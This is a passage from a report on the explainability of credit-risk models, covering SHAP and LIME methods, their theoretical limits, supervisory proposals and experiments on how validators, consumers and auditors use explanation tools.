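where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the model's average output when it knows only the inputs in S. To calculate v(S), the software keeps the applicant's own values for those inputs and fills in the rest from people in a reference group. The fraction in the formula is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

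With two inputs there are two orderings, so each term has a weight of one half. Take an applicant with a predicted default risk of 0.30, and compare her first with the bank's recent borrowers, whose average risk is 0.10. Adding her income alone raises the figure to 0.14, and adding her missed payments alone raises it to 0.22. The shares are

income: ½ · [(0.14 − 0.10) + (0.30 − 0.22)] = 0.06

missed payments: ½ · [(0.22 − 0.10) + (0.30 − 0.14)] = 0.14

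Now compare her with applicants whom the bank sent to manual review:

| | Recent borrowers | Applicants in manual review |
|---|---|---|
| No inputs known | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Income only | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Missed payments only | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Both known | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share for income | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Share for missed payments | 0.14 | 0.03 |

The main reason has changed from missed payments to income, though the model and the applicant are the same. Many people in manual review have also missed payments, so hers hardly set her apart, but most of them earn more than she does. Both columns satisfy completeness and contain no errors.

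*Do not explain without context* (2021) gives a similar example, using a simple credit score equal to 5/3 of wages plus 2/3 of savings. For one customer, wages had the most positive effect when the customer was compared with the whole population, but the most negative effect when compared with people who had repaid. In a formula like this, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the customer's figure and the group's average, so the customer evidently earned more than the average person but less than the average person who had repaid.

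Once somebody has chosen v, only one way of dividing the credit satisfies Shapley's conditions, completeness among them. Advocates of SHAP often cite this uniqueness, but it does not extend to the choice of v. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes several versions that differ in how they use the model and the data, and finds that the choice can change the character of an explanation as well as its numbers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) points out that the usual comparison with an average also has a weakness, because there may be no real case with the average output. If half the borrowers have a risk of 2 percent and the other half 18 percent, the explanation compares the applicant with an average of 10 percent, which is not the risk of any borrower.

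The result also depends on which output the bank explains. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes that a single boosted-tree credit model can supply a score in log-odds, a probability, and a decision to accept or refuse. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 8 percent, and it explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with a customer whose risk is 4 percent. Giving that customer the applicant's income raises the risk to 6 percent, giving them the applicant's missed payments raises it to 20 percent, and doing both raises it to 30 percent. The Shapley values for the probability are 6 percentage points for income and 20 for missed payments. For the decision, income gets zero, because changing it never changes the outcome.

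A chart of SHAP values is therefore hard to interpret without a record of how the bank produced it. The validator should ask to see:

- the model version and the output that the explanation covers
- the reference group, including who is in it, the dates, the number of records and the reason for choosing it
- how the software fills in unknown inputs
- the algorithm, its version, the number of samples and the random seeds
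- the question that the explanation should answer, and for whom.

The last item should determine the reference group. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing reference data to fit the comparison the reader wants. A validator who wants to know what drives estimates across the loan book could use all applicants. For a refused customer, applicants the bank only just approved are probably a better choice. The bank should specify the reference group in its policy, because a developer who chooses afterwards can try several and keep the one that produces the least awkward reason. The validator can check for this by recalculating a sample of explanations with another defensible group and counting how often the main reason changes.

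The number of samples matters because the exact formula takes too long to calculate directly as inputs are added. Ten inputs require 512 sets for each input, and thirty require about 537 million. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore use a random sample, and Hwang and colleagues show a case in which two runs on the same model gave a refused applicant top-three lists with nothing in common. Boosted trees have a faster exact algorithm. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Solution Space*, recommend it for a bank's fraud model and describe the resulting records as stable and reproducible, but they don't test this. Exact calculation removes the sampling error, but a new reference group or a refit of the model can still change the result.

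### Correlated inputs

Filling in unknown inputs is especially difficult when inputs are correlated. For example, a bank's model might use only income, while the bank's records also contain monthly spending, which is perfectly correlated with income. The model estimates an applicant's risk at 0.30, and the average estimate is 0.10. If the software draws a replacement income from anyone in the reference group, regardless of the applicant's spending, then knowing only her spending leaves the estimate at 0.10. Income gets credit for the full 0.20 difference, and spending gets none. If the software instead draws only from people who spend the same amount as she does, they also have the same income, so knowing her spending alone raises the estimate to 0.30. Each input then gets credit for 0.10.

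Researchers call these the marginal and the conditional version. A validator checking whether the model uses a prohibited input needs the marginal version, because the conditional one can assign importance to an input the model never uses. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) also prefers the marginal version for explaining the model itself, and accepts that it involves impossible people such as teenage grandmothers. With boosted trees, the software may have the model score a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history. No past loan resembles that case, so the score is close to arbitrary, but it is still included in the average. The conditional version avoids most impossible people and may help show that a permitted input acts as a proxy for a prohibited one.

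In the example, income and spending together get 0.20 in both versions. Reporting strongly correlated inputs as a group therefore avoids some of the problem, though the bank then can't say which of them mattered.

Refitting the model creates a further difficulty. If income and spending carry nearly the same information, one fit may rely mainly on income and the next, equally accurate, mainly on spending. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) assume that the fitting procedure can produce models that rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders. They prove that no ranking can then match every such model, stay the same across all of them and put every pair of inputs in order. (They call the last condition completeness, but it is unrelated to shares adding up.) The proof is that a fixed ranking must put either income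 or spending first, and it is then wrong about the model that relies on the other.

The theorem is correct, but its assumption already contains most of its conclusion. Its practical importance depends on how often refits reverse a ranking. Caraker and colleagues describe the order of a correlated pair as a coin flip, which holds only if the two inputs are interchangeable. Their lending example uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are not interchangeable because the ratio also contains information about debt. They also derive that boosted trees should exaggerate the importance of the input that the first tree happens to choose by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9 this factor is 5.3, but it was about 1.3 in their own simulation with trees three levels deep.

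One proposed remedy for SHAP feature rankings that change with the random seed is to fit the model 25 times or more with different seeds, average the SHAP values, and report a tie where the order of features is uncertain. The average is useful to a validator who wants to know what models of this type generally rely on, but it does not suit a refusal letter, because only one of those models was used to refuse the applicant.

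### What an attribution cannot reveal

Correlation is not the only obstacle. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result that does not depend on it. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete, in the sense of adding up, and linear. A method is linear if, for any model that simply adds up separate functions of single inputs, it explains each input from that input's function alone. SHAP has both properties. (Caraker and colleagues report the theorem as saying that the two properties can't coexist, which is a mistake.)

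The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input varies continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the reference group falls outside the range that interests the reviewer. Second, for any behaviour the reviewer has in mind within that range, the family of possible models includes models that behave that way there and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

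Under these assumptions, a reviewer who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when she asks how the model behaves near the applicant. Suppose she wants to tell models whose estimate rises with income from models whose estimate falls. Sensitivity is the rate at which she recognises one type and specificity the rate at which she recognises the other, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

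specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what she could achieve by tossing a coin.

An example with one input shows why. An applicant earns 30,000 and everyone in the reference group earns 50,000. In model A, the estimated risk falls steadily from 0.30 at 30,000 to 0.10 at 50,000. In model B, it first rises to 0.34 at 33,000 and then falls to 0.10 at 50,000. Completeness requires the attribution to equal 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 for both models. With 2,000 more income, the applicant's risk falls to 0.28 under model A and rises to about 0.33 under model B. The applicant wants to know how a small change in income would affect her risk, but she can't learn this from the attribution because it depends only on the estimated risks at 30,000 and 50,000.

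This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that attributions usually mislead, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that for one family of very simple curves, the attribution has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. Their experiments used neural networks, and the theorem as written does not cover boosted trees, because their output changes in steps rather than along straight lines. But a developer could build close copies of models A and B out of steps, so a validator of boosted trees should still take the result seriously. A constraint that stops the estimated risk from rising with income would rule out model B, though 2,000 more income might still make no difference to the estimate.

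Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. This works particularly well for boosted trees. When only income varies, the output can change only at the income thresholds in the trees, so one run between each pair of neighbouring thresholds gives the exact curve. Testing combinations of inputs is much harder, because trying every combination of 20 values for each of ten inputs would take about ten trillion runs.

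The reliability of explanations may matter most for applicants close to the cut-off. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and others that, for these applicants, attributions that vary smoothly from case to case can fail to show which change would reverse the decision. People who control a model or its explanation settings can also deliberately produce plausible but misleading explanations.

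### Interpretable models, tested explanations or tested outcomes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concludes from such problems that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. Her central argument is that if an explanation had perfect fidelity, matching the model everywhere, the bank could use the explanation and discard the model. Any less faithful explanation is wrong about some applicants, and usually nobody knows which ones. Rudin also disputes that opaque models are much more accurate than interpretable ones on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as credit records.

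A generalised additive model is one alternative to the boosted trees. It fits a separate curve for each input and adds up the results, so a validator can inspect all thirty curves. She would see the rise in risk between 30,000 and 33,000 on the income curve without using an explanation method.

Critics reply that such a model may miss interactions between inputs. If the boosted trees prevent 60 more defaults in 10,000 loans, giving them up harms borrowers as well as the bank. Correlated inputs are also a problem for interpretable models. Caraker and colleagues note that the lasso, a common way to fit a short scorecard, tends to keep one input from a correlated group and drop the others. The validator can read the scorecard exactly, but the next refit may replace income with spending.

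Supporters of post hoc explanation argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the whole model. If SHAP ranks the number of calls from the collections department first, the validator has found leaked data, and the exact share attributed to each input hardly matters. For other uses, the bank can test whether the explanation is good enough for the purpose. It could take 500 refused applicants, improve the input named in each explanation, and count how often the estimated risk falls. If it falls for 490 of them, the bank has fairly good evidence for using the explanations to advise similar customers.

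However, the test requires running the model again, and a bank that can do that for every applicant no longer needs the attribution for this purpose. A good result for one use is also weak evidence of reliability for another. Mestre and colleagues therefore propose a combination for their fraud model, with SHAP for every transaction, counterfactuals for disputed payments and a weekly set of extracted rules for compliance staff. The division seems sensible, but they base it on their own ratings from 1 to 5. Rule extraction scores 3.90 for overall usefulness and SHAP scores 3.82, and raising SHAP's auditability rating from 3 to 4 would reverse the order. A validator would need measurements from the bank's own system before relying on such a ranking.

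Others consider outcome testing more important than either approach. The bank wants its decisions to be accurate and fair, and a sensible-looking explanation does not make them so. A count of repayments would reveal the 60 excess defaults described earlier even if nobody understood the trees. Comparing refusal and default rates between groups of applicants can also reveal a disparity that no chart of individual cases would show.

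But lenders learn outcomes late, and they never learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. Past outcomes also can't show how the model will behave in conditions missing from the data, but a validator who sees that the estimates depend heavily on a temporary support payment can raise the problem before the payments stop. And a lender can't use the model's overall default rate to explain a refusal to an applicant who asks for a reason.

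For the personal-loan model, the bank should probably have to justify using boosted trees instead of an additive model. It can fit an additive model to the same data with modest effort and compare the two on later loans. If the results are close, Rudin's argument for interpretable models is hard to reject.

### The supervisors' view in the BIS paper

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names and not for the BIS, propose a compromise between these positions. They call a model explainable if people can say why it produced an output, even if its inner workings are too complex to follow. They treat explainability as a matter of degree and would require more of it for more critical decisions.

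Existing rules treat opaque models in important uses as high-risk and subject them to closer checks, so the demand for explanation is greatest for the models that are hardest to explain. Rules differ on vendor models. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a purchased model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it, whereas Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information.

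The paper suggests that, for critical decisions, supervisors could require interpretable models or sufficiently informative explanation techniques, probably several at once. Developers would have to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on a simpler one in varied conditions. The most contentious proposal is a waiver for models that fall somewhat short of the explanation standard but perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the firm would test stability often, monitor outputs, strengthen human oversight and install automatic cut-outs for extreme situations. If the decisions could seriously affect customers or the firm's soundness, the firm would also have to be ready to stop using the model quickly. For capital calculations, supervisors could allow such models only for certain exposures or set a stricter minimum on the resulting capital.

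Proving superior performance takes a lot of data. Suppose 3.0 percent of borrowers default under the boosted trees and 3.6 percent under an additive model, with 10,000 comparable loans per model. If defaults are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25 percentage points, so the 0.6-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors. With 2,000 loans per model, the same gap is about one standard error, and correlated defaults would weaken the evidence further. Large banks could therefore qualify for a waiver much more easily than small ones.

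The waiver also does not settle what the bank tells refused applicants. Guidance from the international association of insurance supervisors, which the paper summarises, offers one option. It would let insurers limit complex AI to challenging and refining traditional models. A bank could do the same by basing decisions on the additive model and sending an application to a person whenever the boosted trees give a very different result. If the additive model's result led to a refusal without such a review, the reason would come from a model that the validator can read.

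## What experiments show about explanation tools and their users

Proofs show that a feature attribution can mislead its reader, but not how often a bank's software does so on real credit records. Blattner and Spiess (2023), working at Stanford University with FinRegLab, measured this in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* for products from seven software companies and for several free tools. They knew of no other public, independent evaluation of commercial explanation tools for consumer lending. JPMorgan Chase helped fund the study, and large lenders would presumably welcome favourable results, but many were unfavourable.

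The researchers used records from a national credit bureau on about 650,000 Americans who applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. They fitted models to half of the records to estimate the chance of a serious default within two years, and ran most tests on the other half. Logistic regression, the simplest model, multiplies each input by a fixed weight, much like a scorecard.

| Model | Inputs | AUC |
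|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5. Some companies also supplied their own models, which performed about as well as the two complex ones.

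Most of the tools used SHAP or LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To explain one applicant's estimate, LIME software generates many similar applicants, runs the model on all of them, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, with the closest cases counting most. The weights in that formula are the explanation. They can be a good summary if the model behaves almost like a straight line near the applicant, but a poor one if its estimates change abruptly there.

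### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and the regulations discourage giving more than four. The researchers therefore had each tool name four inputs for each of 3,000 applicants. The study counted these applicants as refused because the boosted trees put their risk of default above 10 percent. Five companies took part, and the researchers added four free versions of SHAP and LIME.

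Nobody knew the true reasons for these estimates, so Blattner and Spiess measured fidelity indirectly. Suppose a tool attributes a refusal to heavy card use, two missed payments, a short credit history and many recent applications. In the neighbour test, they looked for another applicant nearly identical on those four inputs. If the model would accept that person, something else must have contributed to the refusal. In the perturbation test, they changed the four inputs, mostly in the applicant's favour, and ran the model again. A faithful explanation should name inputs that lower the estimated risk when they improve. They repeated both tests with four inputs picked at random.

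| | Four SHAP tools | Three LIME tools | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complex models** | | | |
| Neighbours the model would accept | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in estimated risk | −4 points | +1 point | 0 |
| Applicants accepted after the change | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| **Logistic regression** | | | |
| Neighbours the model would accept | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Change in estimated risk | −7 points | −12 points | +1 point |
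| Applicants accepted after the change | 9% | 16% | 2% |

LIME did little better on the complex models than picking inputs at random. On logistic regression, it lowered the estimated risk more than SHAP did, probably because its straight-line formula suits that model. A validator who found that LIME worked on the bank's old scorecard would therefore have learned little about how well it would work on boosted trees.

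Two other tools also used SHAP but did much worse on the complex models than the four in the table. Their neighbours were accepted in 15 and 24 percent of cases. The four better tools listed the inputs that raised the applicant's risk the most, while these two listed the inputs with the largest effect in either direction. Suppose card use adds 3 points to an applicant's risk, a long credit history removes 2.5 and a missed payment adds 2. A tool that ignores the sign would list the long credit history as the second reason for refusal, even though it lowered the applicant's risk. Validators can check in a few minutes how a tool sorts its list, and this may be the study's most useful finding for them.

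The commercial tools did not have significantly higher fidelity than the free ones. A bank may still want to buy a commercial tool for its support or record-keeping, but the validator should test it as thoroughly as a free one.

These results do not prove that the better SHAP tools found the true reasons. Applicants who match on card use probably also have similar total debt and numbers of accounts, so a tool could pass the neighbour test by naming an input that is only correlated with the real cause. Blattner and Spiess checked for this by also changing the input most closely correlated with each named one. For both complex models, changing the inputs that the four SHAP tools named had a larger effect than changing the correlated ones. But this result is an average over 3,000 people, so the tools could still have given many of them wrong reasons. The perturbation test may also have favoured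 SHAP, because SHAP's own calculation similarly replaces an applicant's values and records the change in output.

Changing the four inputs named by even the best tool moved only 15 percent of refused applicants below the cut-off. In a model with 652 inputs, any four usually account for a small part of the estimate. Many applicants were also far above the 10 percent cut-off. In addition, the researchers changed the named inputs without changing others that would normally move with them. When a real borrower pays off a card, for example, her total debt also falls.

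The researchers also asked the companies for a feasible route to approval within a year, preferably with no more than four changes. For the boosted trees, the proposals averaged 62 changes and got 36 percent of applicants approved. The most successful tool got 98 percent approved, but it proposed 235 changes per person. About a quarter of the changes proposed for the boosted trees were outside the range the researchers had observed in any borrower over a year.

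The inputs given as reasons for a refusal often differed from those an applicant would need to change to be approved. For the boosted trees, the two sets typically shared one input, and for 37 percent of applicants they shared none. A bank that turned its list of reasons into advice would therefore often point customers to the wrong inputs, even if every reason were correct.

### Disagreement between tools

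In the same study, two of the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.4 of the four reasons per applicant for logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. Two LIME tools agreed on 1.1 and 0.3. Some of this decline comes from the complex models' larger number of inputs. Two lists of four drawn at random from 44 inputs share 0.36 entries on average, while two drawn from 652 share about 0.02. The LIME tools therefore agreed more than chance would predict in both cases.

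Blattner and Spiess seem to overstate, for these refusals, how much grouping related inputs helps when they write that it removes much of the disagreement between the better tools. With 14 groups such as "credit utilization" or "severe delinquency", average agreement on the complex models rose from 1.8 to 2.25 reasons, which removes only about a fifth of the disagreement. It rose to 3.1 when they grouped inputs by loan product, but with only four groups, two tools could count as agreeing that the reason was a credit card when one had identified a high balance and the other a missed payment. On logistic regression, the LIME tools agreed more than the better SHAP tools under this scheme, which suggests that the groups were too broad to distinguish good tools from bad ones.

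The choice of model affected the reasons even more than the choice of tool. The reasons that the better SHAP tools gave for the boosted trees and for the larger neural network overlapped by 30 percent on average, although the two models are about equally accurate. An auditor who finds that customers' reasons changed after the bank replaced its model should not assume that either set is wrong, because each may describe its own model correctly.

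For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists, 84 percent of whom already encountered this kind of disagreement in their daily work. The researchers used the interviews to develop measures of disagreement, and they called for better ways to tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones when two methods conflict. The neighbour and perturbation tests partly meet this need, because a validator can run them on both explanations and see which does better.

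Researchers at Arthur, one of the seven companies in the FinRegLab study, proposed a way to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes training a model both to predict accurately and to produce outputs on which explanation methods agree. The developer decides how much weight agreement gets. This could produce a simpler model that is easier to explain. But a validator could no longer treat agreement between those methods as independent evidence that they are right, since the developer trained the model to produce it. She would need to test the explanations another way and compare the model's accuracy with that of one trained only for accuracy.

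### Fair-lending checks

Blattner and Spiess also tested whether the tools could find the inputs behind differences between racial groups. Under the American law they applied, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended the harm, unless it meets a legitimate business need that a less harmful alternative could not reasonably meet. A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, the minority group's approval rate divided by the majority's. If a bank approves 48 percent of minority applicants and 60 percent of majority applicants, the ratio is 0.8. Lenders often use 0.8 as a benchmark, and some use 0.9.

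The records did not include race, so the researchers inferred it from applicants' names and where they lived. They compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic White applicants. To measure fidelity, they gave the groups the same distribution of the named inputs and recorded how much the disparity fell. In a separate test, they changed those inputs in a favourable direction.

The tools that worked well combined how strongly each input was associated with race and how much the model relied on it. Tools that used only the association with race did poorly, because an input can differ greatly between groups and have almost no effect on the estimates. Tools that removed one input at a time and measured what changed also did poorly, perhaps because correlated inputs carried much of the same information. The better tools each produced a list of ten inputs, and these lists often had at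 least five in common.

Dropping a few of these inputs, as the companies recommended, barely reduced the disparities but considerably reduced accuracy. Automated methods that included fairness in the fitting produced a range of models with smaller disparities and little loss of accuracy. Those models kept their advantage with a different mix of applicants. A developer may therefore show a validator a correct list of the inputs that drive a disparity, and a new model without them, yet have barely reduced the disparity. The validator should ask what alternative models the developer tried and how their approval and default rates compare.

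The complex models were more accurate and had smaller disparities than most of the simple ones, which weakens the assumption that a simpler model is fairer. But every model in the study had large disparities by industry standards, and none had been through the repeated fair-lending reviews that a lender would normally carry out. Such reviews might change the comparison.

The study also found that some tools identified inputs that explained a significant part of the change in a model's estimates and accuracy when the researchers applied it to data from another period. This could help a monitoring team decide where to look for the cause when it sees 360 defaults and the model predicted 300.

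The study has several limits. The bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so neither they nor the companies could turn the results into the reasons a customer would read. The researchers did not compare interpretable models with explained ones. They also did not test how well people understood the tools' output, so a list that passed every test could still confuse a validator.

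### Newer tests of SHAP on credit data

Explanation software has changed since 2023, but no study of similar breadth seems to have repeated these tests. Newer studies are narrower and often rely on old public datasets. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares SHAP rankings between different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest inputs kept similar ranks across models, while the ranks of those in between varied a lot. The paper recommends looking more closely at any input with a high but unstable rank before using it in letters to customers or reports to regulators.

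The study summarises agreement with Kendall's W, which for n inputs is

W = 12 · Σ (r̄ᵢ − (n + 1) / 2)² / (n³ − n)

where r̄ᵢ is the average rank of input i over all the models. W is 1 if every model gives the same order, and close to 0 if many models give random orders. A high value can hide instability in the middle. Suppose a bank refits a model with ten inputs many times. Inputs in first, second and seventh to tenth place always keep their ranks, but the four in third to sixth place come out in random order. Their average rank is 4.5, and W is about 0.94. If the bank used this ranking to choose four reasons for a letter, two of the four would be random picks from the middle group. A validator should therefore ask how often each reason changes, and not accept W alone.

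Stability alone is also a poor guide. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) compares explanation methods on a public set of German loans. LIME was the most stable method, scoring 0.00 against 0.03 for SHAP, where lower is better. But it was also the least consistent with the other methods, at 1.18 against 0.45. Three versions of SHAP chose the same top ten inputs, and LIME chose only six of those. A tool that gave every applicant the same four reasons would be perfectly stable, so a validator should measure fidelity first.

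SHAP values can also be unstable because the model itself gives very different estimates for similar applicants. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) derives this from the fact that SHAP values add up to the estimate. Suppose a model has three inputs, and each SHAP value varies by no more than 0.5 percentage points among very similar applicants. Their estimates can then differ by at most 1.5 points. If the estimates differ by 4 points, at least one SHAP value must vary by more than 0.5 points, however carefully the bank runs the software. In one of the paper's examples, people of almost the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs.

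The paper therefore recommends looking at many people's SHAP values together, for example by plotting each person's age against their SHAP value for age. A validator who looks at one refused 40-year-old might conclude that the model penalises people for being 40, while the plot could show that age helps most people aged 39 or 41. Even this plot can mislead if the effect of age depends on other inputs, as it usually does in boosted trees.

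### Whether seeing inside a model helps people catch errors

An accurate explanation helps only if its reader makes better decisions with it. People can over-rely on a system by following a wrong output or under-rely on it by ignoring a correct one. An explanation that makes people trust every output more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance, so experiments need to include cases where the model is wrong.

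*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, reports a series of experiments in which people used a model to help estimate the sale prices of New York apartments. The final version, from 2021, covers about 3,800 online participants. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some participants were shown a model with two inputs and others one with eight, and some saw the model's weights while others saw only the result.

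Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, such as an inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

A common test of comprehensibility is whether readers can predict what the model will do, and the visible weights helped them do that. But the weights also made it harder to find where the model was wrong, which validators need to do. A bank that wants to know whether its charts help validators should therefore include some faulty outputs in its tests and count how many the validators catch.

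The participants were not specialists, and they judged single predictions. A validator has more time and studies the whole model, and the weights are much more useful for that. She can see from a single line that the model adds a large sum for every extra bathroom, even before an unusual apartment comes up. The result probably applies more directly to lending staff who review applications one after another. If overload was the cause, a bank could try flagging unusual applications before showing staff how the model works.

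The FCA's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports a later online experiment that used credit decisions instead of apartment prices. Participants received different kinds of explanation and judged whether a decision made with an algorithm's help contained an error. According to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary by the Australian finance industry association AFIA, listing the data the algorithm had used made it harder for people to spot incorrect data but easier for them to challenge faulty reasoning.

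Suppose an applicant's file records her income as 3,000 pounds a year when she earns 30,000. She may overlook the missing zero in a long list of correct facts. But if the system refused her because she moved house recently, the same list may help her see that this is a poor reason, given everything else the lender knew. Transparent explanations that raised people's confidence did not reliably make them better at finding errors. The FCA concluded that firms should test how consumers make decisions in the relevant setting and not rely only on the attitudes consumers report.

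The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) describes a correction for the experiment's three main comparisons, which lowers the usual 5 percent significance threshold to about 1.7 percent for each. In a pre-test, 87.5 percent of judgements were correct, which left little room for an explanation to help, though the main experiment was more complex.

These were consumers. An internal auditor would probably find the missing zero by comparing the file with a payslip, a check the explanation did not prompt the applicant to make. But the distinction between wrong data and wrong reasoning also applies to auditors. One audit test may need a display of a few values to verify, while another may need a full account of the inputs.

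### Data scientists and their own tools

Technical training does not seem to prevent over-reliance. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a generalised additive model, which shows one curve per input, to examine data with planted faults. They then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same tools. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Some used a chart to rationalise a suspicious pattern instead of investigating it.

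A credit validator could make the same mistake. Suppose the curve for age has a sharp peak at exactly 38. One explanation is that many people take on a mortgage at about that age. Another is that a developer filled in missing ages with the average, 38, and that people with missing ages default more often. The validator could easily come up with the first explanation and continue the review. To tell which is right, the validator has to count how many records give an age of 38 and find out where those records came from.

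The finding about additive models is particularly important for the argument over interpretable models. An additive model's curves are the model itself, so people who misread them aren't being misled by an inaccurate explanation. Replacing boosted trees with an additive model would remove one source of error, but validators would still need to read the curves correctly.

Data scientists are the closest of these groups to model validators, who often have similar training and use the same software. But a validator's job is to doubt a model someone else built, and their bank may require specific tests. Both should reduce over-reliance, but the study did not measure by how much. The study is also six years old, and more people now have experience with SHAP. That experience may help them read its charts correctly, or only make them more confident in a wrong reading.

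### External auditors and evidence from AI

External auditors, who check a company's financial statements for its investors, sometimes make the opposite error. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) tested in *Man Versus Machine* whether auditors give less weight to evidence when it comes from an AI system. Earlier research had found this tendency, called algorithm aversion, in other settings. In one of those earlier experiments, identical advice about stock prices influenced people more when they thought it came from a person.

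An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail. In it, 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with an average of four years of experience, reviewed a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Evidence from the auditors' own firm suggested that the allowance was 28 million dollars too low. The bank's management disagreed and preferred no adjustment.

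The researchers told some participants that the evidence came from the firm's human specialists and others that it came from its AI system. The reports and the descriptions of their accuracy were identical. They also varied how management had valued the property behind the loans. In one version, management applied market data uniformly, and in the other it relied on the judgement of loan officers. The participants then proposed an adjustment, on average as follows (in millions of dollars):

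| Management's method | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Market data, applied uniformly | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| Loan officers' judgement | 22.13 | 19.94 |

When management used market data, auditors whose evidence came from AI proposed an adjustment 8.6 million dollars smaller. This looks like under-reliance on the AI, because the bank had reason to choose favourable data. It used only the two most aggressive of three property price indices, while the audit firm used all three. When management relied on loan officers' judgement, the source of the evidence made no significant difference.

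Afterwards, both groups rated how credible their firm considered the evidence on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.92 for evidence from human specialists and 5.61 for evidence from the AI system, not a significant difference. The auditors gave the AI evidence less weight even though they reported that their firm considered it nearly as credible. A bank that surveyed its staff about whether they accept evidence from its AI tools could easily miss this difference in weight.

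The evidence that management's method changes the effect is rather fragile because it depends on excluding 29 people who answered questions about the case incorrectly. With all 199 participants included, the interaction between source and method was not significant (p = 0.16, even in a one-sided test). Researchers commonly exclude inattentive participants, but real auditors can also misread a file. The 8.6-million gap under market data was considerably clearer among the remaining participants (p < 0.01).

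Only 4 percent of these auditors had used an AI system on an audit, and such systems are much more common now. Later studies have examined what causes the aversion. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, argue that auditors probably use the source of evidence as a shortcut, especially when they are not thinking hard about its content. Gies College of Business (2025), which employs one of the original researchers, reports that, according to a newer study, how a firm describes an AI system's ability to adapt also affects how much people rely on it.

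In an article published by the Illinois CPA Society (2026), researchers report a peer-reviewed study of highly experienced auditors. Those who lacked the digital skills now in demand reacted defensively to advice that specialists had prepared with AI. The researchers had instead expected the auditors to be sceptical of opaque algorithms. If the finding is right, explaining the algorithm more clearly may not help these auditors much, because their reaction concerns their own position more than the system. Training might help more, though firms would still need to test whether trained auditors use the advice better or merely accept it more often.

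These experiments concern evidence that AI produces for an auditor. An internal auditor who examines a loan model has a different task, because she is checking the AI system itself, and a general distrust of it might even help her. The results apply more directly when she uses AI as an audit tool, for example to read 400 validation files and flag the weak ones. If she discounts a correct warning because a machine produced it, a deficient validation will remain in place.

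### The missing experiments on validators and internal auditors

No published experiment seems to have tested whether explanation tools help model validators or internal auditors find more faults in a credit model. The nearest evidence comes from people with different skills, incentives or tasks. These studies also don't establish that technical people rely too much on tools and auditors too little, because the difference may come from the tasks. The data scientists interpreted charts of a model, while the auditors weighed an AI system's evidence against a client's estimate.

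Expertise probably changes which faults a reviewer notices. A data scientist is more likely to suspect leaked data, and an auditor is more likely to ask why a bank chose two price indices out of three. But a reviewer who knows that a fault is possible can still miss it by accepting a plausible story about the chart or giving less weight to the source. The experiments provide even less evidence on how long reviews take, since they mainly measured people's judgements. A tool that helps a validator find the same fault in two days instead of five would be valuable even if it did not help find more faults.

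One reason for the gap may be that validators are few and busy. Suppose half of them would find a certain planted fault without a tool and 70 percent would find it with one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90 people

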